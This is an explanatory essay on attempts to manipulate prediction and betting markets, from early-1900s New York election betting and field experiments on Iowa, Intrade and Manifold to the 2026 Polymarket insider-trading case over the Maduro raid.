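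The parties also bet on elections. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City's politics, reputedly kept a fund for betting, and Republicans on Wall Street were said to have one too. In 1900 Tammany's leader, Richard Croker, made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan, although he did not favour him. In 1916 Democrats complained that money was arriving on Wall Street to lengthen Woodrow Wilson's odds and so discourage farmers in upstate New York from voting for him.

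For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for complaints of manipulation and found 46. Nineteen alleged that bettors had driven the odds away from their proper level. The other 27 alleged cheaper tricks. In a wash bet, two confederates bet with each other at false odds for publicity. In a bluff, someone offered a bet at false odds and withdrew it when anyone accepted.

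They then compared the odds before and after each complaint, using 2,185 quotations for the favoured candidates in races for president (1,235 quotations), governor and mayor. After a complaint about Republicans in a presidential race, the Democrat's price fell by about two points and recovered the next day. After a complaint about Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points in two days and then fell back into the previous week's range. The wash bets and bluffs had little effect.

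Rhode and Strumpf conclude that the pushes wore off within days, but their estimates give less support to this for Democratic pushes. The price range for the week before ran from nine points below the race's usual level to eight points above it, so the price could return to that range and still be distorted. Three days after the complaint, the price was about six points above the usual level. When they included races for governor and mayor, it was still almost five points above on the fifth day. The typical complaint of serious manipulation came four days before the vote, so a push that lasted five days would have lasted until the polls opened.

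A complaint is also weak evidence that anyone manipulated the price. Good news for a Democrat would raise his odds without any manipulation, and his opponents might allege it anyway. The general accuracy of the odds is more persuasive evidence against manipulation. The eventual winner was ahead in almost four-fifths of the quotations from the last 90 days of a race, excluding even odds. Most of the alleged manipulation favoured the leading candidate, which should have left favourites overpriced, but favourites won more often than their odds implied.

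*Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) examines two markets on Berlin's 1999 state election. Someone in the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, emailed the party's mailing list, and a subscriber passed the email to the people running one of the markets. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan) describes the episode as a party calling on its supporters to inflate its price. The party had a clear motive, because it needed 5% of the vote to win seats and voters dislike wasting a vote on a party that will fall short.

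Trading in the party's contracts increased after the email, but so did trading in every other party's, so it is unclear from the volume how many members obeyed. The Free Democrats finished with 2.2% of the vote and did not enter parliament.

### Eleven planted trades

The weakness of all this evidence is that nobody knows which trades were meant to move the odds. Rhode and Strumpf avoided this problem by making such trades themselves. In 2000, one of them made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa that limits each person's stake to $500. He traded about every ten days between 20 July and 4 November. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index decided which party he favoured, so the trades could not reflect any knowledge of the race. He traded in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to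 last.

The Iowa Electronic Markets offered two kinds of contract on the same election. One paid out on the candidate with the most votes, and the other paid according to each candidate's share of the vote. Real news should have moved both prices. On seven occasions the researcher traded in only one of them and watched the other to see whether traders believed there was news.

A typical push was $240 in the winner contract, $120 in the vote-share contract, or both. The 11 trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded in the market. On average they moved the price by 4% of its value in the first half-hour. Half of that change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Pushes in the winner contract alone moved its price by 7%, and that change disappeared within five hours. The vote-share contract barely moved after these pushes, so traders apparently did not think there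 was news.

Some of the trades had longer-lasting effects. When he traded in both contracts at once, the price moved only about 2%, but the change lasted about a day. Rhode and Strumpf point out that someone with real inside information would trade in both, so other traders had more reason to take these trades seriously. The trades in the second half of the experiment moved the price by 8%, and that change also lasted a day, although the market had grown by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the people who joined late were less experienced and easier to fool.

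The pushes were large for Iowa, where $240 was more than a quarter of an average day's trading in the winner contract. But he usually supported each one with only a couple of waiting orders, of $80 at most, and did not keep buying as the price slipped back. The experiment therefore mainly measured how quickly a price recovers after the pusher stops. A rich partisan who kept buying would be a much harder test for the market.

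### Two raids on George W. Bush's price

TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin, ran the most influential market on the 2004 US presidential election. Twice that autumn someone sold so many Bush contracts at once that the price collapsed. Within three minutes on the afternoon of 15 October, it fell from 54 to 40, rose to 50 and fell to 10. The exchange gave Rhode and Strumpf a record of every trade, without the traders' names.

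| | 13 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the selling | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Value of the trades | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Fall in Bush's price | 12.8 points | 44 points |
| Time before the fall was no longer statistically detectable, counted from the end of the selling | About 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Result if the seller bought back at once | Gain of at most $1,635 | Loss of at least $2,735 |

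TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the October fall, and a columnist at *National Review Online* accused the seller of trying to help John Kerry. The seller's method supports the accusation. Someone who thinks a price is too high would normally sell gradually, to sell as much as possible before the price falls. This seller sold 4,416 contracts in two minutes, in a market that normally traded about five a minute, and accepted far lower prices than necessary.

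The press noticed the raid, and Rhode and Strumpf accept that it may have succeeded as publicity. They compare the $21,000 with the $200,000 that a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* would have cost. But much of the coverage was about a suspicious trade, which would not have persuaded many readers that Bush was losing.

They also observe that recovery seems to have become faster over time, taking days in New York, hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports. Part of this pattern comes from the records, because the New York odds were recorded daily at best, so a recovery that took an hour in 1904 would appear to have taken a day. The attacks also differed in kind, and none of the modern ones lasted longer than half an hour.

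### The man who kept buying Romney

Rothschild and Sethi studied a far more persistent buyer. Intrade, an Irish exchange that grew out of TradeSports, handled more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 presidential election. Intrade gave them a record of every trade over two years, with account numbers in place of names. The trader they call B made 22,738 trades, nearly all of them to buy Mitt Romney or sell Barack Obama. He reversed a few of these bets and held the rest to the end. He accounted for about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks. When Obama won, he lost his whole stake of $6,882,186.

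His effect on the price was clearest on election day, 6 November. That afternoon the list of waiting orders included bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Each winning contract paid $10. To push Obama's price above 71, traders first had to buy every contract offered at 71 or less.

Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange with almost identical contracts, as the news came in, but it hardly moved for hours on Intrade. Trader B spent more than $375,000 between 7.30 and 9 p.m. to hold the Intrade price there. When he withdrew, it jumped to the Betfair level.

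Other traders could see the gap, which had been between five and ten points for months. To profit from it, they had to buy Obama contracts on Intrade and bet against him on Betfair, keep enough money on both exchanges to cover the worst case, and accept the risk that the pound would change in value. On election night it would have taken more than $100,000 to buy up the offers near 70, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade in time. A price can therefore stay wrong in a busy market when the traders who know it is wrong don't have enough money on that exchange.

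The trader's $6.9 million loss overstates what it cost to hold the price. He lost about 33 cents for every dollar his contracts would have paid if Romney had won. If Betfair was right and Romney's true chance was five to ten points lower than Intrade's price, the trader overpaid by $1 million to $2 million in total, and the rest of the loss came from an ordinary losing bet. The campaigns and their allies spent about $2.6 billion on that presidential race.

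### Conviction, hedging or manipulation

Trader B may simply have believed Romney would win. Betting on only one side doesn't prove manipulation, since 87% of Intrade accounts never changed sides. Supporters routinely overrate their candidate's chances, and more than 30% of those who intended to vote for Barry Goldwater in 1964 expected him to win, though he lost by a landslide. Rothschild and Sethi object that someone who believed in Romney's chances should have bought his contracts on Betfair, where they were consistently cheaper, but they concede that Betfair was harder to use, especially for an American.

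He may have been hedging, betting on Romney to offset a loss he would suffer elsewhere if Romney won. In 2004 share prices fell when early exit polls suggested that Bush would lose, so a trader who had bet against shares might have wanted protection against a Republican victory. That link had gone by 2012. During the first debate, which Obama was widely thought to have lost, his Intrade price fell from about 71 to 65, but share futures slipped slightly instead of rising. Rothschild and Sethi therefore consider a hedge against the whole share market unlikely, though they cannot exclude one against particular companies. A hedger would also have had no need to defend a price for hours.

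Rothschild and Sethi lean towards the view that the trader was manipulating the market for political ends. The best evidence is his large standing orders. Better-informed traders can take a big offer left open while votes are being counted, so someone who wanted to make money would have cancelled it and waited. They add that he withdrew just as voting ended in Colorado, which they call the last swing state to close its polls.

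The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Iowa and Nevada, which both campaigns had contested, voted until 10 p.m. Eastern, so a trader who cared about turnout had a reason to continue for another hour. Early results were also discouraging for Romney by 9 p.m., which would have made a sincere believer pause. At about 10 p.m., when hardly any voters were left to encourage, Trader B returned to back Romney at a much lower price, which looks more like hope than an attempt to influence turnout.

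The orders certainly distorted the price, whatever the trader intended, but they probably changed few minds. People were posting pictures of the strange order list on Twitter that afternoon, Intrade's price could easily be compared with Betfair's, and Obama was still well ahead even on Intrade.

### The French trader of 2024

In October 2024 Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose from around 50 cents to above 60, while polls had him about level with Kamala Harris. Four accounts had bet about $30 million on him by the middle of the month, and many people suspected that the bets were meant to create momentum for him. Polymarket investigated and said that a French citizen with a background in finance controlled all four accounts. It said it had found no sign of manipulation and concluded that he was betting on his own view of the race.

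The man, who called himself Théo, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had no political agenda and wanted to make money. He thought polls were missing Trump supporters who did not want to admit their choice. He said he had paid a polling company to ask people whom they expected their neighbours to vote for, and that the answers were much better for Trump. After Trump won, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put his profit at about $85 million, across more accounts than Polymarket had first identified.

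Before the result, an informed bettor of this size and a manipulator both buy a great deal of one contract, raise its price, and say they believe in it. Manipulation can work only because others cannot tell the two apart. If other traders knew that a buyer had no information, they would sell to him until the price came back. The planted trades in Iowa affected prices longest when they looked most like an insider's.

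The way a person trades is a better clue to motive. Théo said he opened more accounts to disguise himself because other traders stopped quoting good prices when they saw his first account buying. This suggests he wanted to buy cheaply, whereas someone seeking headlines would want the price to move sharply, as the TradeSports seller evidently did. Théo also bet heavily that Trump would win the popular vote, but few news reports quoted that contract, so it would have been a poor way to influence anyone.

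Where a person bets is a weaker clue to sincerity. Trump was generally cheaper on other exchanges than on Polymarket, so Rothschild and Sethi's objection to Trader B's sincerity applies equally to Théo. Polymarket had the depth he needed, and most rivals could not offer that to a foreigner with $30 million to bet. Trader B may have preferred Intrade for a similarly ordinary reason.

Trump's victory did not settle the matter either. Suppose someone thought Théo was equally likely to have good information, which put Trump's chance at 85%, or to have none, in which case the chance was 60%. Trump's victory should raise the probability that Théo had good information only from 50% to about 59%. A defeat would have lowered it to 27%, and Théo would probably now have Trader B's reputation. The result also doesn't show Théo's motive, because a manipulator who bought the same contracts would have made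 the same $85 million.

The evidence that Théo was betting for profit is how he traded, his own explanation, and an investigation by a company with an interest in clearing its largest customer. He never published the polls. Together these make profit by far the most likely motive, and nobody has produced evidence of another.

The trader's buying probably raised Trump's price on Polymarket, but Trump also gained on other exchanges, so it cannot explain the whole rise unless traders there were copying Polymarket. Readers who dismissed the price as one rich man's opinion ignored a forecast that turned out to be better than the polls. In a laboratory experiment by Choo and colleagues, participants who were told only that manipulators might be present also often disregarded prices that pointed to the right answer.

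## Experiments that tried to push market prices

Nobody knows for certain what Trader B meant to do, or how the price would have moved without him. Economists can avoid both problems by placing bets themselves in randomly chosen markets, because they know their own motive and can compare those markets with similar ones they left alone. Rhode and Strumpf's planted trades in Iowa were one attempt, but they covered a single election.

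### Bets placed and withdrawn at the racetrack

Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to move the odds on horse races in the 1990s. American racetracks pool the bets on a race, take a cut and divide the rest among the people who backed the winner. A horse's odds therefore depend on its share of the pool, and the track updates them while people are still betting. If a horse has $5,000 of a $50,000 pool, another $1,000 bet on it raises its share from 10% to almost 12%.

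In *Asset market manipulation*, Camerer (2008) wanted to know whether a large bet would lead other people to follow it. He recalls a story about the banker Nathan Rothschild, who supposedly had early news of the Battle of Waterloo. In the story, some of his agents sold British shares to make the news look bad, while others bought cheaply for him from people who panicked. A gambler could try this at a racetrack by betting heavily on a horse he does not expect to win, waiting for the crowd to follow, cancelling the bet, and backing a different horse at longer odds.

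For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and cancelled them before the race, so they cost him nothing. He compared each horse with one at similar odds that he had not backed. His bets visibly shortened the odds, and other bettors tended slightly to bet on the same horse. The net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

In the 1996 working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, he concluded that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. In the published version, he suggested that some had and others had not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The second explanation is less reassuring because the odds would have moved if more bettors had followed his bets.

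Some bettors may still try to move prices by placing large bets and withdrawing them before the race. In 2013 the California Horse Racing Board looked into several large bets that customers had withdrawn minutes before races, including one of about $30,000 (Andersen, 2013, *Hollywood Park*).

Because Camerer took his money back, his experiment shows little about a partisan who buys a contract and keeps it.

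### How a manipulator could make the price more accurate

Robin Hanson, who had helped design the Policy Analysis Market, argued that manipulators can make a forecast more accurate. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), he and Ryan Oprea adapted a standard model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle.

In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows what a contract is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at their best guess of the contract's worth. Since heavy buying might come from noise traders, dealers raise the price less than they would if they knew the buying was informed.

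Let σ be the typical uncertainty about the contract's worth before anyone trades, and u the typical size of the noise traders' net order. In the model, each contract bought moves the price by

σ / 2u

and the informed trader's average profit is

σu / 2

Suppose σ is 20 cents and u is 1,000 contracts. The price moves one cent for every 100 contracts, and the informed trader makes $100 on average. Trading reduces the price's typical error from 20 cents to about 14.

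If a manipulator whose orders nobody can predict joins the market and raises u to 3,000, the dealers learn less from any given order, so the price moves one cent for every 300 contracts. The informed trader can hide among the extra orders and trades three times as much. The smaller price impact and the larger trades cancel exactly, so the typical error is still 14 cents, but the informed trader now makes $300. The extra money comes from the manipulator, who trades without information and loses.

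The manipulator does improve the price when information costs money to get. If it takes $150 of research to work out what the contract is worth, and the profit from trading without the manipulator would be $100, nobody would do the research and the price would stay wrong by 20 cents. His trades raise the profit to $300, which makes the research worthwhile and cuts the error to 14 cents.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator cares about money but also wants the price to be close to a target of his own. The other traders do not know the target, but they know what it is likely to be on average. They allow for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. Only the unpredictable part of his trading matters, and it acts as noise. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to markets on climate change, where he would welcome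 rich manipulators with a political agenda. In Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*, the economist Michael Giberson describes the effect as a subsidy for informed traders.

An early version of the argument, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders do not mind risk and can learn more by making an effort. Real traders do mind risk, and they run out of money. On election night in 2012, people who could see that Intrade's price was wrong did not have enough cash in their accounts there to correct it.

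The other traders must also know roughly which way the manipulator is likely to push. If the dealers in the example expect no push on average and he buys 2,800 contracts, the price ends up about nine cents too high. The manipulator must also be unable to change the outcome. If he can, as Dai and colleagues found with Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, he takes money from ordinary traders instead of losing it to informed ones.

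Even when all of this holds, the price becomes more accurate only on average, which is little help to a newspaper reader who sees it on a day when it is wrong. Giberson concedes that the possibility of manipulation puts an implied asterisk next to every price. The economist Eric Zitzewitz answered him in a post with "Accuracy Isn't Everything" in its title, which Giberson links to in *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*.

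### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory test that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, volunteers traded a single asset whose value depended on a fact that each of them knew only in part. According to Choo and colleagues, certain traders in some of the markets also received a payment that depended on the median transaction price. One extreme price hardly affects a median, so a manipulator who wanted the bonus had to influence many trades, and he lost money whenever he paid more than the asset was worth.

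The manipulators did make higher offers, but the other traders allowed for them, and the market's prices were no less accurate than without manipulators.

In a blog post, Hanson counts this experiment as confirmation of the model, which overstates the result. The model predicts that manipulators can improve accuracy, but the experiment found only that they did not reduce it. The experimenters also supplied all the information, so traders could not respond to the manipulators by doing more research, and the improvement in the model depends on that response.

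*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, tested whether manipulators could fool people who watch a market without trading in it. These observers had to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Prices reflected the traders' information only partially, but they improved the forecasts significantly. When some traders had a stake in what the observers forecast, they tried to mislead them, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

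Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter got the opposite result in 2013. Their forecasters watched a market and made costly investments based on what they saw. The prices helped when there were no manipulators, but with manipulators they contained no useful information, and inexperienced forecasters did worse than if they had guessed. Deck, Lin and Porter had designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, to see whether a strong attack could break a market that otherwise worked. The attack succeeded, so the earlier results depended on how strong the manipulators were.

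### Five-point pushes in 817 markets

Laboratory experiments usually involve a handful of markets and a few minutes of trading. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi ran a much larger test for *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, using Manifold, a website where anyone can create a market. Its roughly 10,000 active users traded in a currency called mana. They could buy 100 mana for $1 and give their winnings to charity at the same rate, but could not exchange them for cash. They also competed for places on the site's leaderboards. Events that the site priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

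Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 yes-or-no markets, each with at least ten traders, on subjects from artificial intelligence to the war in Ukraine. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price had risen by five points, bought "no" in the second until it had fallen by five, and did nothing in the third. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days.

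Because the experimenters chose at random which markets to push up and which to push down, the two groups were alike on average. Without the pushes, their average prices should have stayed close to each other. The pushes created a ten-point gap, and they also caused any gap that remained later.

| Time since the push | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 points | 0% |
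| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the push remained after 60 days. The 60-day estimate is uncertain because prices drift apart for many other reasons over that time. The true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from three to eight points, but it was very unlikely to be zero. The estimate includes 46 markets that had already closed, and without them the gap was 5.9 points.

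The other measurements show which markets resisted the push. The table compares how much of it had faded after a week. Metaculus is a forecasting website where people give probabilities directly instead of trading.

| Kind of market | Share faded, markets with more of it | Share faded, markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
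| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading so far | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and several of these features are correlated, since popular questions have more traders and more comments. But all five differences point in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the push had faded after a week, so most of it remained.

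### Why the pushes lasted

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders dislike risk and have limited money. When somebody pushes the price too high, each trader bets only a little against it because a larger bet would be too risky. In one simulation, the price starts at 50% with 11 traders whose opinions differ widely. When the price is pushed to 55%, only about 40% of the increase fades, leaving the price near 53%. With 61 traders, 82% of the increase fades.

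Traders may also learn from the price. If they put 80% of the weight on the current price and 20% on their own opinion, a push in the 11-trader market fades by only 16%. If they trust the price completely, the push never fades. This would explain why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check another forecast.

The reward for correcting these prices was also tiny. Manifold has an automated market maker, which sells "yes" and "no" shares from its own stock. When it holds 1,000 of each, the price of "yes" is 50%. It usually sets prices to keep the product of the two stocks constant, and under this rule raising the price to 55% costs about 106 mana and buys about 201 "yes" shares. A trader who knows the right price is 50% can push it back and expects to gain what the pusher overpaid, which is about five mana, or five cents for charity.

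Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets in which a push would have cost more than 200 mana ($2). Many of the markets they did push had little trading, and a false price can last a long time when nobody is looking at it. According to their registered plan for a follow-up to *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 104 of the more than 500 markets they pushed had any trading in the day before their bet.

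Much of the disagreement with earlier work comes from how much information traders had for judging the right price. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation have little effect on prices beyond a short transition. It relied on evidence such as Camerer's racetrack experiment, in which the bets stood for about 12 minutes and their effect vanished within about 20. Racetrack bettors see many similar races and probably agree roughly on what a horse's odds should be, and the result is known within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf pushed prices in a presidential election market, where traders could compare them with polls and a related contract.

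The earlier experiments were also too small to detect small, lasting effects. A researcher who makes a few trades in one election can see a price return to its earlier level within hours, but could easily miss a lasting one-point shift among the ordinary movements of a campaign. These movements average out across hundreds of markets.

Five points may also have been a good amount. Rasooly and Rozzi think it was large enough to measure and small enough to look like an ordinary opinion. When a price drops from 54 to 10 in a few minutes, as Bush's did in 2004, everyone can see that something odd has happened.

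### Markets with money at stake

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They pushed half the markets up and half down at random. They moved prices by four points because they worried that another series of exact five-point bets would look suspicious. Their average bet was $15.72, and the largest was $175.

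The gap started at eight points and shrank to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so about 42% of the push had faded. Manifold closed most of the markets on the day the researchers had planned to finish, which left 21 of them without a price for the seventh day.

The pushes faded faster than in the first experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 51% of the push faded in the mana markets and 43% in the sweepcash markets. The comparison is rough because it covers only 110 markets, but it shows no sign that real money made prices harder to push. Correcting a price still earned little. At prices near 50%, someone who undid a typical $15.72 push could expect to gain about 60 cents.

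It is unclear whether such pushes would last on Polymarket. Rasooly and Rozzi think they might last longer in a very large market, because other traders would need more money to reverse them and might take an expensive trade as a sign of good information. They also think their experiment understates the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts and leave persuasive comments.

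But a larger market also offers a larger reward for correcting a false price. Ibrahim and Zaki found that about $21,800 of buying typically accompanied a five-point move on Polymarket. If that buying pushed the price from a correct 50% to 55%, a trader who reversed it could expect to make about $1,000, enough to attract professionals. Large, closely watched markets are therefore probably harder to push than Manifold's, at least for someone who buys only once. Thin markets on obscure questions are much more like those in the experiment, and often no poll or other forecast exists to expose a false price.

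### Forecasts that people stop believing

A manipulator can also do damage by making people distrust the price, even without moving it much. Choo and colleagues tested this at the University of Exeter in 2018 and 2019. Each session had eight traders and four "managers", who had to make a decision using only the market's prices.

In each round, one of three possible states, X, Y or Z, was true. Four traders learned one state that was false, and the other four learned the other false one. If Y was true, for example, one group knew that X was false and the other knew that Z was false, so together they had enough information to identify Y. The eight then had two minutes to trade three assets, one for each state. The asset for the true state paid 10 points and the others paid nothing.

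The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 points, and choosing a wrong one lost 400. They could also vote for the status quo, which paid a safe 100. Every 100 points was worth £1. If q is the chance that a policy is right, voting for it beats the status quo when

400q − 400(1 − q) > 100

or when q is above 62.5%.

In about half of the rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other two policies. In seven sessions, everybody knew whether a round had manipulators. In the other seven, everyone except the manipulators knew only that the chance was 50%.

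| Manipulators in the market | Others knew whether there were any | True state had the highest price | Votes for the highest-priced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% |

The markets in the second row had no manipulators, and their prices were as reliable as those in the first row, but managers who suspected manipulation followed them less often. If a single manager's vote had decided the policy, always voting for the highest-priced one would have earned her 374 points on average, compared with 237 for the votes managers actually cast.

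Even with manipulators present, following the price was better than ignoring it. Rules that followed the highest price whenever it was at least twice the next highest earned roughly 130 to 230 points, against 100 for the status quo. The managers' votes were worth less than 100 points, because many managers voted for a policy the market had rated lower. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes went against the market. Some of those managers were presumably trying to outguess the manipulators, and it cost them money. In 28 rounds, one price was at least four times the next highest, and that price pointed to the true state in 25 of them.

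The manipulators also earned more than 600 points on average, compared with about 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly. Manipulation did more harm here than in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment, and the design helps to explain why. Two of the eight traders were manipulators, each trader could offer to buy or sell only one unit at a time, and four of the eight had no way to tell the true state from the one the manipulators were promoting.

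Student volunteers who see only two minutes of prices are a poor stand-in for a government or a newspaper, which can also look at polls. But the loss of trust fits a study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, cited by Choo and colleagues. When some participants had a reason to mislead the rest, markets did better than group discussion, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. Someone who wants the public to ignore an accurate forecast may be able to do so without moving the price, by persuading people that someone else has manipulated it.

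### A simulated market with one very rich trader

The experimenters on Manifold and in Exeter could not afford to act as a trader with a third of a market's money. Smart and colleagues simulated such a trader in an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated bettors follow fixed rules. They then observed the resulting price.

The bettors trade a contract on an election with two candidates. Public opinion wanders at random, and in every round each bettor receives a private, imprecise reading of it. He then revises his valuation. If s is his stubbornness, between 0 and 1, his new valuation is

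(1 − s) × the new reading + s × his old valuation

Suppose public opinion stands at 50%, the readings are accurate, and a bettor starts at 10%. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the typical value in the simulation, he moves to 38%, then 46%, then 49%. With a stubbornness of 0.9, he moves to 14%, then 18%, then 21%. Each bettor then decides how much to buy or sell based on his valuation, attitude to risk and budget, which starts between $100 and $1,000. The program matches the orders, raising the price if there are more buy orders and lowering it if there are more sell orders.

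The rich trader, or "whale", follows the same rules but has far more money and a persistently wrong valuation. In most of the simulated markets, other bettors soon counteracted him. The distortion grew with the size of his error and his share of the money, and both stubborn and herding bettors prolonged it. Sometimes the price swung back and forth before it settled.

A simulation like this can help identify which features matter. In this one, a single rich trader and a crowd that copies the price are worse together than either is alone, which agrees with Rasooly and Rozzi's model and is hard to test with real money. The simulation cannot show how much real traders copy the price, because the researchers chose that number, or how long a distortion would last, because its rounds do not correspond to hours or days.

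The rules also favour price recovery, because every bettor gets free new information about the truth in every round, which always pulls the price back. Traders in a market on a secret military operation have no comparable source of information. The whale is also merely mistaken, as Trader B may have been, whereas a deliberate manipulator could time his trades for, say, the last hours before a vote, when a short distortion would be enough.

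Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on the size of trades or on each person's total stake, particularly in election markets. They treat this as a precaution because nobody has yet shown that prices sway voters. An exchange can enforce such limits only if it knows who its customers are. Théo used at least four accounts, and Polymarket connected them to one man only after an investigation.

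## The Maduro raid bets and trading on secrets

Researchers who push a price know no more about the outcome than anyone else, so their experiments cannot show what happens when a bettor already knows it. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The evening before, someone using the name "Burdensome-Mix" finished buying about 436,000 Polymarket contracts that would each pay $1 if Maduro was out of power by the end of the month. Prosecutors say the buyer was Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces who had helped plan the raid. His trial in Manhattan, the first in the United States for insider trading on a prediction market, began on 7 December 2026.

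### The soldier's bets

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke joined the planning around 8 December 2025, and in connection with his work he signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. On 26 December he opened a Polymarket account. From 27 December to the evening of 2 January he made 13 "yes" bets on questions such as whether American forces would enter Venezuela and whether Maduro would lose power by 31 January. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) puts the total staked at $33,934, while the Justice Department puts it at $33,034.

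He had first tried to open an account at a CFTC-regulated exchange. Lowe, a defence lawyer who went through the court papers, writes in *Polymarket Insider Trading and Federal Wire Fraud* that the exchange turned him down and that he contacted its customer support three days in a row to try to get the decision reversed. He then used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to reach Polymarket's offshore platform. His purchases of the main contract, on Maduro being out by 31 January, grew as the raid approached.

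| When | "Yes" contracts bought |
|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | 14,600 |
| 1 January, evening | 73,700 |
| 2 January, morning | 90,300 |
| 2 January, 8.30 to 10 p.m. | More than 250,000 |

These contracts cost him $32,538, or about 7.5 cents each. President Trump announced Maduro's capture at 4.21 a.m. on 3 January, and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents. Prosecutors put his profit on all the bets at $409,881.

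Polymarket's blockchain shows every trade by every wallet (the address that holds a trader's money) but not who owns the wallet. Reporters and social media users noticed the Maduro bets soon after the raid, and Polymarket reported them to the government. Van Dyke had paid for the bets through an account at an American cryptocurrency exchange that he had not used all year. Prosecutors say he sent most of the proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account. On 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, claiming to have lost access to his email.

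A prosecutor said the evidence consists of Polymarket, bank, cryptocurrency exchange and email records, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). The CFTC also has a screenshot that Van Dyke saved in November 2025 after asking an AI tool whether the government discloses Special Forces operations.

His bets were easy to spot because he used a new account, bet on only one subject, and did most of his buying in the last hours. Someone who had spread the same purchases over several weeks, using an old account with a varied history, would have looked much more like an ordinary trader.

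### The trial

The indictment has five counts. Three come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and swaps, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The wire fraud count carries up to 20 years, and the count of making an unlawful monetary transaction, for moving $300,000 of the proceeds to his bank, carries up to ten. The CFTC (2026) also filed a civil complaint seeking restitution and penalties.

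Van Dyke pleaded not guilty on 28 April. One of his lawyers said he expected few disputes about the facts and that the case would depend largely on motions to exclude evidence and dismiss the charges. The attempt at dismissal failed, and the defence now disputes the facts. In his opening statement on 8 December, defence lawyer Mark Geragos called the prosecution an "abomination" and promised that Van Dyke would testify. He said his client had not used any nonpublic information, and that nobody had yet given the order to seize Maduro when Van Dyke placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). The trial had not gone beyond opening statements by the end of that day.

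The point about the order is weaker than it sounds. A soldier who knew his unit was preparing a raid, and thought it had a 40% chance of going ahead in January, would have valued each contract at 40 cents, more than five times the 7.5 cents Van Dyke paid on average. The planning was therefore a valuable secret before anybody approved the raid. But prosecutors still have to prove that Van Dyke bet because of what he had learned at work.

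Van Dyke's lawyers also want to argue that such betting by soldiers was not widely considered illegal. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), prosecutors reply that other people's bets are irrelevant unless Van Dyke knew about them at the time and they shaped what he thought the rules allowed.

### When a secret makes a trade illegal

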